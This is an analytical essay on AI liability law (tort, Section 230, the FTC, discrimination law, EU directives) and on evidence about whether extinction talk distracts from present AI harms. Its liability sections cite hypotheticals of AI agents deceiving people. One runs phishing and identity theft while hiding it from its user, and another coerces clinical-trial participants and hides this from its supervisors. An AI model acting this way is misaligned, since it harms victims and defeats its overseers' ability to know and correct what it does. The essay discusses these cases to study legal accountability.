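Negligence law recognises a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of a careless developer's AI sales agent that defrauds a customer and a chatbot that causes a child severe distress by talking to them in a highly sexualised way. Under settled negligence doctrine, neither victim could recover from the developer or anyone else. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem" and wants judges to fix it by widening the duty of care.

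Tort law is a poor fit for many of the harms that critics stressed in 2023, because biased facial recognition, misinformation and lost privacy seldom cause physical injury. It fits suicides linked to chatbots much better, but critics hardly mentioned those that year.

### Developer, deployer and user

An AI system often passes through several firms before it harms anyone. One company trains the model, another adapts it, a third sells the service and a customer gives it instructions, so each can blame the others.

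*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal identities, and it hides what it is doing. The user has been careful and has no way of finding out. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer neglected and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

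Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close this gap. To hold the developer liable, a victim would have to prove that the AI agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Some torts depend on a state of mind, so the bill lets a court presume that the agent had the intention the court would infer if a person behaved similarly. The developer can try to rebut this presumption.

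Ramakrishnan sees serious difficulties in holding developers responsible for the "torts" of their models as if the models were employees. He would instead ask whether the developer was careless in releasing an agent that behaves this way. Both approaches are meant to give the victim a claim, but the bill would make a developer pay even if it had not been careless.

### Speech and Section 230

Section 230 protects an online service from liability only for information that someone else provides. The statute counts anyone responsible for creating or developing the information, even in part, as a provider of it. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this definition to a flatmate-matching website that made its users answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation. The site had helped develop the discriminatory content, so it lost its immunity for that part of the service.

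Section 230 protects platforms that spread AI content better than it protects chatbot developers, because the defence depends on somebody else having provided the content. A company has a weak claim to that defence when its own chatbot composes a sentence. The claim is stronger when an AI search tool quotes a web page, and stronger still when a social network hosts pictures that users made with another company's model.

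The First Amendment may protect developers more. In its 2026 comments to the FTC, ICLE argued that AI companies exercise editorial judgment when they choose training data and set rules for outputs, much as a search engine does when it ranks results. It quoted a federal judge who saw "a strong argument" that the First Amendment protects search results from most kinds of civil liability. It also argued that users have their own right to receive a chatbot's answers.

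Courts probably won't accept the analogy in full, but if they did, many claims would fail regardless of what tort law provided. ICLE itself lists defamation, fraud and speech that is part of a crime among the exceptions. The defence is also weaker against a claim about missing age checks than against a claim about an opinion. It is unclear how courts would treat cases in which the words themselves cause the harm, such as dangerous advice that a user follows.

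### The reach of the FTC

The FTC can act without an injured claimant, so it appeals to people who worry about diffuse harms. TechFreedom and ICLE objected to an FTC proposal to treat hidden ideological distortion in AI outputs as deception. Their objections concern accuracy and bias rather than injury, but they show how much the agency's power depends on what a company has promised.

ICLE accepts that AI providers are generally subject to the FTC Act but argues that a deception case needs a concrete, material misrepresentation, and that AI companies promise little. OpenAI tells users that "accuracy will never reach 100%", and other providers give similar warnings. A boast such as Grok's description of itself as "truth-seeking" may be too vague to count as a misrepresentation. ICLE concedes that fine print cannot always stop an advert from being misleading.

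An unfairness case depends on injury instead. ICLE thinks the FTC would face a First Amendment problem if it treated a chatbot's false answer as the injury. It relies on a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court protected even a man who lied about winning the Medal of Honor. This is a good argument about chatbots that get history wrong, but it is less convincing if the answer leads a user to take a fatal dose, because the injury is then the poisoning and not the false belief.

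Berin Szóka, TechFreedom's president, said the FTC could no more regulate bias in AI services than bias in encyclopedias or cable news. His colleague Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official, was more sympathetic to the agency's aim. He said consumers deserve to know when a company has designed an AI system to pursue objectives other than the ones it told them about. He thinks the FTC needs no new theory and should apply its 1983 deception policy. His position is close to the existing-law stance, although he reads the law more narrowly than Bedoya or Khan did.

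Under both groups' arguments, the FTC could still sue a company that advertised its chatbot as safe for children without checking whether it was, but it would be much harder to sue a company that made no promises. ICLE also rejected the suggestion that the FTC Act broadly pre-empts state consumer laws, so those laws would remain available.

Even when the FTC wins, its remedies are weaker than they used to be. For decades it recovered money for consumers by going straight to federal court for an injunction. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2021, so in an ordinary Section 5 case the agency now has to go through an administrative order, which is slower.

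### Proof of disparate impact

Discrimination law covers financial and dignitary losses that negligence law mostly ignores, but plaintiffs face obstacles that are largely about evidence. Suppose hiring software passes 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The pass rate for Black applicants is 75% of the rate for white applicants, below the 80% that 1978 federal guidelines used as a rough warning sign. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, so she needs records from the employer or the software vendor to calculate either rate.

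The employer can then defend the software as a good predictor of performance. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that this defence is too easy to make for machine learning, which is designed to predict. If managers have given Black workers unfairly low ratings, a model can predict those ratings accurately and reproduce the unfairness. The firm also usually holds the data that the applicant would need to find a fairer method.

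Existing law also has gaps. Since 2001, private citizens have been unable to sue for disparate impact under the main civil rights statute on federally funded programmes, which covers most hospitals. No general statute bans unequal effects caused by software.

Existing law thus supports the deflection argument more for some harms than for others. A firm whose chatbot contributes to a death faces a serious legal claim, and one that lies in its adverts risks action by the FTC. A firm whose system quietly gives some people worse service may owe them nothing, regardless of whether federal policymakers are focused on extinction risk.

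### Europe's two directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including cloud software, as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Manufacturers can be liable even if they were not careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

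The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, or breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the injury. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

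Breaking a pre-release testing rule can therefore help an injured person win a later lawsuit, which is the opposite of what the deflection argument implies.

But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a European in Louis's position could not claim compensation under it.

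In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have helped people harmed by AI bring claims under national fault-based laws, which in some countries cover discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a firm's fault caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

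The EU dropped its proposal on AI liability six months after the companion AI Act, which imposes duties of testing and documentation before release, became law. The Commission's stated reason had nothing to do with extinction, though the decision superficially resembles the displacement that critics describe. The EU had also just adopted a stricter product liability directive, and the Commission was trying to cut regulation generally.

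### Harm as risk

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, offers a way to reach the critics' conclusion without mentioning extinction. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she examined laws and proposals such as the EU's data protection regulation, the draft AI Act and a US federal bill on algorithmic accountability. She found that lawmakers were converging on risk regulation, which tries to reduce danger in advance through tools such as impact assessments and audits.

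Her argument starts with the difference between a harm, which in the legal sense has usually already happened to someone, and a risk, which lies in the future and is spread over a population. Officials who think in terms of risk look at totals and averages, and may accept severe injuries to a few people if the benefits to everyone else are large enough.

Risk regulation also depends on measuring harms, which is easier for car crashes and wrong doses of medicine than for lost dignity or unfair treatment. A requirement to test that a system is "fair" hides a political dispute about what fairness means, and the engineers or standards bodies who write the test end up settling it. Kaminski also thinks risk regulation tends to assume that firms should fix a system and then use it, when sometimes they should not use it at all.

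A company that assesses its hiring software, records and reduces the error rate, and keeps using the software may have complied with every rule, but an applicant it wrongly rejected still receives no compensation. Most of the laws Kaminski studied did not even give such applicants a right to contest the decision. Without lawsuits, regulators also lose a source of information, because each new case can reveal a danger they had missed.

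A draft of the article dates from August 2022, nine months before the extinction statement, and its main examples are self-driving cars, recruitment and health care. Lawmakers were already turning to assessments and audits for ordinary AI, so it is harder to blame talk of extinction for the preference for these procedures over compensation.

It is also awkward for some of the critics, because the testing and impact assessments that Haven wanted are among the tools Kaminski worries about.

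None of the laws Kaminski discusses gives companies immunity from lawsuits, and she accepts that American tort law would miss many AI harms anyway, because causes are hard to trace, losses are often small and scattered, and nobody is physically hurt. People give much the same reasons for regulating in advance. Kaminski had recommended some of the regulatory tools herself, and she suggests keeping them and adding others, including liability and conditional licences.

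She does give one example of regulation actually displacing liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred patients' injury claims under state law. The bar came from a pre-emption clause in the statute, which Congress could have left out.

Licensing, which West distrusted, can strengthen liability. Sharma (2025) observed that plaintiffs had had little success against technology companies in court, though this may be out of date because she wrote before most of the lawsuits over chatbot deaths. She proposed requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products, which would give courts a professional standard of care like the one they use for doctors.

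### Making firms pay for near misses

Fear of catastrophe can also be a reason to increase AI firms' liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil starts from the concern that advanced AI could cause disasters as severe as human extinction and concludes that American liability law is far too lenient.

Weil reasons that a developer takes the profits from a dangerous model while strangers bear much of the danger. Making the developer pay for the damage would correct this imbalance, but courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. He expects them to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have released the model. If nobody knows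 how to make such a model safe, a company could follow all of those practices and still cause a disaster for which it owes nothing.

Ramakrishnan disagrees with this account of the law. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. He thinks a jury would have little sympathy for a developer that released a model it knew it could not control.

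Because negligence is narrow, Weil proposes strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. The law already imposes it on a few unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger biting off your hand and rubble from dynamite hitting you. The owner or blaster has to pay however careful they were.

Strict liability still fails for the largest disasters, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that the developer is worth $50 billion:

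- The expected harm to society is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
- The developer's expected loss is 0.2% of $50 billion, or $100 million.
- A safeguard that costs $500 million and removes the danger is well worth it for society, but the developer would save money by skipping it.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants courts to award extra damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse, since they could not collect full damages after a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. The case shows that the developer released a system that deceives people to achieve its goals, and the next deception might have been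 far more destructive.

If the court finds that releasing the system carried the 0.2% risk above, Weil would add the $2 billion of expected harm as punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant. The developer would then have a reason to reduce the danger before a catastrophe. A start-up worth $1 billion could not pay even this, so he would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not release the model.

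Under current law, punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on injuries that did not happen, as Weil acknowledges in a summary of his paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The award in his example is also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards much above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. He thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than a series of court rulings.

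The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never occurred, and the award depends heavily on that estimate. Lowering it from 0.2% to 0.02% cuts the punitive damages from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury at least has evidence of an actual failure. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a regulator can set a cautious rule without defending the exact probability that a jury needs to calculate damages.

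The most serious problem is that a catastrophe may come without a near miss. Suppose only one release in ten produces a smaller accident first. Before release, the developer's expected punitive bill is then $200 million, not $2 billion. Even adding the $100 million it might lose in the catastrophe itself, the total is less than the $500 million cost of the safeguard, so the developer would still skip it. A court could multiply the award by ten to make up for this, but that would bring the ratio to 2,000. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if companies expect few warnings, and that companies might learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents without reducing the large danger. He would therefore tie the damages to how closely the small accidents are linked to the large danger.

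Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability itself. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might find that it took reasonable care and not hold it liable. Near-miss damages would partly restore that incentive under strict liability, since the more dangerous release would lead to a larger award, but only if a near miss happened and the court could measure the difference in risk.

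He also worries that liability would make models less useful. The same code can help a company test its own defences or help a criminal break into someone else's. A developer that has to pay for every misuse will tend to refuse both users, and the public loses the benefit of the company's testing. Weil would address this by subsidising beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about a particular request, and that no government is likely to run a scheme detailed enough to do so.

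Liability can discourage companies from looking for dangers, because claimants can use a company's test results against it. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this worse, because a company could no longer defend itself by showing that it was diligent. This is one of his main reasons for wanting government or independent experts to ensure that developers investigate their models' risks before release.

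## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The second claim in the deflection argument is that talk of extinction leaves lawmakers, reporters and the public less interested in the harms AI causes now. In 2023 critics mostly asserted this without measuring it. Researchers have since used experiments, search data and news stories to test it, and have learned a fair amount about the general public but much less about officials.

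### Reasons to expect a trade-off

Attention is limited in some ways, since a minister has time for only so many briefings and a front page has room for only a few stories. The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argued in *AI and the falling sky* (2024) that existential risk grabs headlines so easily that people give it too much weight and neglect immediate threats. They listed five: biased algorithms, falsehoods that chatbots state confidently, the displacement of creative workers, misinformation and loss of privacy.

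BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) suggested that talk of extinction might draw attention from present harms because a privacy breach looks inconsequential next to the end of humanity. This contrast could make someone care less about privacy even if she had plenty of time to think about it. Neither piece measured anyone's attention, and Jecker and colleagues also wanted people to take extinction seriously alongside other problems.

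In June 2023, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made a similar complaint but relied less on the idea that attention is scarce. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry, and that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the journal that the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". All of this could happen even if public interest in biased software kept growing, so a tenants' advocate might not be invited to testify even though more people cared about her subject.

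*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, broke the distraction argument into causal steps and questioned most of them. Investment in AI did rise, but ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than talk of extinction does, and probably caused much of that talk. More investment would not necessarily stop people from dealing with current harms. The paper accepted that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract people from those harms, though they can do so without mentioning extinction.

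### Reasons to expect the two concerns to support each other

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan helped to draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023), they pointed out that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for the industry. They argued that present harms and extinction risk have the same causes.

One cause is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. For example, a health system wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm used past spending to estimate need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Brauner and Chan gave the example of Microsoft, which rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users.

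They proposed four remedies:

- public oversight of computing power and data
- independent audits
- human control over critical decisions
- more money for safety and for research on social impacts.

Auditors had already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan thought audits might also catch a system escaping human control. This is a good argument for sharing the work of testing, but it has much less bearing on liability. They blamed "limited accountability" and wanted agencies to enforce safety standards, yet none of the four remedies would compensate a patient the algorithm had wronged. Someone can sincerely worry about both kinds of harm without doing anything to change liability.

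Others have linked present harms and existential risk more directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the political and social damage AI does today can worsen other existential risks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by sceptics, argued that work on present harms also counters longer-term risks, because a flawed and not very intelligent system could cause a catastrophe if someone connected it to nuclear weapons. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the Nature editorial, asked why people shouldn't care about both. These are good reasons to care about both, but people may not act on them.

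In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, that they take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus. They accepted that research on long-term safety and work on present accountability could in theory inform each other. In their view, the two stop doing so once people treat extinction as categorically more important than anything happening now.

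They blamed a style of reasoning common among longtermists, who think the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on average, more than most programmes for people alive today could save. By this reasoning, a tenant's right to fair treatment never takes priority over reducing the risk of extinction.

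Loi and colleagues describe a real conflict over priorities, but longtermism is not its only source. A 1% chance of extinction in the next few decades means 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, so someone who accepts that estimate would rank the risk very high without counting future generations. Ranking extinction first also does not require support for weaker liability. Weil, for example, starts from the fear of catastrophe and wants to make AI firms pay more.

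### Experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best direct test of whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology. Nobody took part twice.

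Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as an existential threat. The second read five about immediate harms, the third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would read different content in a similar style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each one. They realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

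The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The effects on those ratings were as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
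|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
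| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if every one were false, three or four would probably fall below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted values account for this.

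Six of the seven effects are positive, including the only one that clearly differs from zero. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction became slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm.

The exception is a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is the study's best evidence of distraction, though the title does not reflect it. It also looks like the contrast effect that BMJ described, because participants thought immediate harms would matter less but were no less likely.

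The effect disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants, each of whom rated every statement about a type of risk instead of one picked at random. Chance is therefore a likely explanation. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the effect could still be real among British readers. The third experiment also doesn't rule out a small effect. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, so a fall of nearly 0.2 points is still possible.

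Participants in the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely. They thought the two would have about equal impact. Rating human extinction as no more significant than biased software seems a little odd, and some participants may not have taken the question literally.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cited the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is a stronger conclusion than the experiments support.

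Each participant read the headlines only once, but critics were complaining about months of repetition. The surveys also date from early 2024, and people who found extinction far-fetched then might react differently to the same headlines now.

A more serious problem is that rating scales do not force anyone to choose. A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a senator with time to push only one bill has to choose between them. The first two experiments also asked people to rank outcomes and offered them a petition to sign, which comes closer to a real choice, but the article's main results cover only capability, likelihood and impact. The experiments also do not capture what editors leave out. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about tenant screening, and its readers then learn less about tenant screening even if the extinction story does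 not change their opinions.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, interpreted the study similarly. It took the result as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but considered the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

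There is little later evidence of this kind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Its questions were about existential risk, so the results cannot show whether respondents became less concerned about present harms.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

In December 2023, before the Zurich experiments, someone who worked in AI governance examined in an online forum post whether attention to extinction had already taken attention or money away from current harms. The author disclosed being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, but complained that both sides made confident claims without evidence.

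The policy record was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. This is only mild evidence against distraction, because introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November was evidence for distraction. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle current harms.

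The author also looked at Google searches before, during and after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023. Searches for critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, and for organisations such as AI Now, mostly held steady or rose. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose.

The author then used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were in both directions. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series usually varies, searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount.

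These estimates deserve little weight. The model assumes that no outside event affects both sets of searches, which is unlikely when so much was happening in AI. People search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI. The model also failed one of the author's own checks, implying that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a researcher known for working on that risk.

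Critics' follower counts on Twitter grew at least as fast during and after the spring coverage as before it. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who criticises exaggerated claims about AI, gained followers in sudden jumps. This may be because they attacked the extinction statement and reporters wanted to hear from the other side. If so, talk of extinction gave them a larger audience, but perhaps mainly for arguments about extinction rather than present harms.

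Funding for work on current harms also continued. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants to groups doing this work in 2023, and ten American philanthropies announced in November that they would give more than $200 million, without saying over what period. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the extinction statement. AI safety research also received large sums, including $336 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Loi and colleagues. Neither figure shows that one field took money from the other.

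The author also considered whether worry about climate change had distracted people from air pollution, and decided that the comparison settled very little.

The main weakness is that almost all of this is before-and-after evidence from a year when interest in AI generally was surging. If searches for "algorithmic bias" had risen by 20% but would have risen by 50% without the extinction statement, that would be a substantial distraction, but a chart of the searches would show only growth. The figures make a collapse of interest in present harms unlikely, but they cannot rule out slower growth. The author called each strand of evidence weak and concluded that together they gave "some reason" to doubt the distraction claim.

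### What the press covered

If extinction had crowded out other subjects, this should be visible in news coverage. The largest count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 16,312 English-language articles that reported some negative effect of AI. They appeared in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and one article could count towards several categories.

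Just over half of the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political manipulation. Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 32.9%, including privacy in 13.6% and discrimination in 13.0%. Existential risks, meaning extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.24%, just over half the share that covered discrimination. Coverage of existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at only 9.0% of articles.

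The researchers sorted the articles with GPT-4o, an AI model. In a check against 1,060 summaries that people had classified, it put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. Many paywalled articles were also missing. These flaws probably don't explain such a large gap. The bigger problem for testing distraction is that the published shares combine nearly three years of coverage, which could hide a far higher share for extinction in June 2023. Counting articles also treats a passing mention the same as a front-page story.

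A related study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), examined 12,385 articles from six countries. It put extinction in a broad category that also included ordinary failures of AI systems. In the United States, that category appeared in 20.0% of articles, and discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20.2%. Within the broad category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards.

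The American figures also show why a count of stories about discrimination is a poor guide to pressure for enforcement. Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxic content more than any others, in 36.1% of their articles. But some of these articles were complaints that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives, or that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Only the second group of stories is about harms that might lead to a discrimination case.

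Press coverage of AI's dangers grew overall. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared articles from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The share containing language associated with danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the language of warning became about three times as common. A warning might concern either extinction or faulty medical advice, so the study does not show which subject gained. But the total amount of worry about AI in the press was evidently not fixed.

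### What officials chose to discuss

Critics have a stronger case about official agendas. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) described a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the subjects governments discuss at meetings such as the British summit. Their review of 167 academic papers thoroughly documents researchers' concerns, sorting the harms into 14 categories, including bias, privacy violations and environmental damage. They did not review government documents in the same way, so the size of the gap is their own judgement. The forum author's count of the summit roundtables gives that judgement some support.

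The British case shows that a few people can change a government's agenda without voters first losing interest in biased software. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023. His government also turned its AI Foundation Model Taskforce towards safety, put the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth in charge and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. But the taskforce was not an enforcement body, so its new focus did not take investigators off discrimination cases.

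In the US Senate, ideas other than extinction may have drawn attention from present harms. Leach analysed 15 hours of testimony from the six hearings on AI oversight that the Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She argued that three recurring ideas pushed present harms aside: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that it embodies American values and the US must keep its lead over foreign rivals. Altman, for example, told senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat.

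Extinction is not one of the three ideas, which counts against the deflection argument. However, Leach was looking for beliefs about technological progress and the industry's idea of the public interest, so she was more likely to find optimism than fear. Two of the three witnesses at the second hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter that called for a pause in AI development. Still, her analysis makes it plausible that promises such as a cure for cancer can distract senators from present harms at least as well as warnings of extinction.

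A committee's hearing time is much closer to fixed than public concern is. The subcommittee devoted one of its six hearings to journalism and another to election deepfakes, both present problems, but none specifically to housing, hiring or credit. A hearing on tenant screening would have taken some of that limited time, though nothing suggests that the senators would have held one if nobody had mentioned extinction.

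Staff and outside experts influence these choices too. Loi and colleagues reported that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of existential-risk work that grew out of the effective altruism movement, ran a fellowship that placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich was later one of the four senators who led the Senate's AI forums, where Haven gave her evidence. This shows that people worried about extinction had access to an important office, but not that the office dropped any work on present harms as a result. Small groups can also lead debate outside government. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that academics, not politicians, were leading the public debate on AI in Sweden.

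The experiments and press counts make it unlikely that talk of extinction has substantially reduced the public's concern about present harms. It could still divert the officials who decide what to discuss or investigate, because their time is scarce and they don't have to follow public opinion closely. Public concern does limit them somewhat, since voters who worry about bias and lost jobs give legislators a reason to act, and several later laws address both catastrophic risks and present harms. But people can only object to changes they notice. A new summit makes the news, while an agency that opens fewer investigations into screening software may attract no attention, even if the public remains just as worried about biased algorithms.

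## The record of voluntary safety commitments

The third claim in the deflection argument is that companies and governments may have designed their safety promises around future harms, even if the public still cares about present ones. This claim is easier to check than most because the promises are public. Companies made one set to the White House in 2023 and another at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many have also written their own safety frameworks.

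### Which harms the promises cover

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. The first, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to red-team new models, meaning to attack them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour. The companies promised "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models that control tools and physical systems or copy themselves, and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". They also promised public reports on fairness and bias, and ways for users to tell whether AI had made a picture or recording.

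The list therefore included discrimination but not extinction, although it did include models that copy themselves, which worry people who fear losing control of AI. Other present harms got less attention. Labels on AI-generated pictures help people who might be fooled by a fake, but not customers whom a company misleads about its own product. The companies promised only in general terms to protect children, and they made no commitment to check how a chatbot talks to a suicidal user.

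The testing promise also covered only models more powerful overall than any model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it covered nothing on sale when the companies signed. When eight more companies joined in September, the threshold became each company's own most advanced model, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The commitments concerned generative models, so they still would not have covered the formula used to reject Mary Louis.

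The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules, and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues. The companies got no relief from existing law in return. But PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

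In May 2024 sixteen companies made a second set of promises at a summit that South Korea hosted with Britain. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model.

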